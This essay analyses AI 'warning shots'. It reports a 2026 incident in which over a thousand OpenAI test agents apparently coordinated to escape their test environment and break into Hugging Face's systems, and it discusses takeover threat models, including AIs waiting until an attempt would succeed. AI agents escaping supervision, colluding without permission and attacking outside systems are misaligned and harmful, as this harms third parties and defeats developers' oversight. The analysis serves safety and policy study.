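In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated to leave their test environment and attack another company over several days, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The target was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone informed the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI later conceded that it could have responded earlier to some warning signs. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

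OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* suggests that a useful warning has to be timely, sudden and unexpected, and has to make a strong impression. The July attack was sudden, and it was timely if there is still a chance to prevent something worse. It made less of an impression than an event with casualties would have. Opinions differ on how unexpected it was. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* finds little new in it, and SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

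The incidents fit one gradualist prediction well. AI systems that were far from able to take over the world did something harmful, people found out, and the companies tightened their controls. But the incidents were not failed takeovers. METR's August investigation concluded that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test scored them. So the incidents show that AI can escape supervision and cooperate without permission, but they are weak evidence that any AI seeks power. The cooperation is also a bad sign for plans that rely on AIs to police each other.

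A year earlier, in *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that warnings would be unclear, that they would come from weaker AIs, and that people would mostly shrug them off. The first two predictions hold up. The third looks too pessimistic about the immediate response, since OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed its next model, Astra. But it began releasing Astra to selected customers in early September.

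The trend in incidents could help distinguish the two views. Gradualists should expect more incidents, and more serious ones, before any AI could succeed at a takeover. If AIs are learning to wait, incidents should become rarer as the systems improve. But incidents should also become rarer if safety measures are working, so a falling count would be reassuring only if independent investigators could check for hidden misbehavior.

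### Learning from mistakes and preparing early

OpenAI published its technical report on the July attack about six weeks later. If each round of investigation and repair takes that long, and nine months separate an AI that might attempt a takeover from one that would succeed, developers get about six rounds. They get two if progress is three times as fast, and none if the AI waits to make an attempt until it would succeed.

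More rounds of trial and error help only if developers learn something from each one. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast AI companies with NASA, whose engineers traced the probable cause of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire to damaged wiring near a leaky pipe and redesigned the spacecraft. When an AI misbehaves, they say, its developers usually retrain it until the behavior is rare, without finding out why it happened. This is a stronger objection to relying on trial and error than the one based on takeoff speed, because it would apply even if progress were slow.

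The expected speed of takeoff also affects which work is most useful. Astral Codex Ten argues that in a fast takeoff, researchers would need a complete theory of alignment in advance, with no chance to test it on similar systems, and the first developer would have great control over what happened next. In a slow takeoff, researchers could experiment on systems slightly below human level, but many companies and governments would shape the outcome and nobody would be in charge. People who expect a slow takeoff would therefore do better to put more effort into influencing policy and less into getting every technical detail right beforehand.

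Alexander's *Book Review* describes the same division over policy. Most people in AI safety, including Alexander, want to make companies more transparent, study how AI systems form goals, and decide on stronger measures when the danger is closer and easier to understand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't expect a clear enough warning for this approach to work and wants to ban research on more capable AI now. Gradual disempowerment would need a different response. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI do what its developers intend would not be enough, because competition creates the pressure to replace people, and they say nobody has a plausible plan for stopping it.

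Whether to act before any visible sign depends on how long a measure takes to set up and how much warning one expects. Within weeks, a company can require a second person's approval for dangerous actions. An international system for monitoring large computing centers might take years to negotiate, so someone who expects one year of warning has to start before the warning comes, and someone who expects three may have to as well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare waiting for a visible sign to watching early humans make fire and asking to be woken when humans are halfway to the moon. That point came millions of years later, two days before humans reached the moon.

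*Preparing for a warning shot* points out that governments respond more easily to a demonstrated failure than to a forecast, but may draw the wrong lesson from it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq because some officials already wanted to. They also note that COVID did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous, although many scientists thought a laboratory accident might have caused the pandemic. In both cases, the response depended heavily on which plans already had support.
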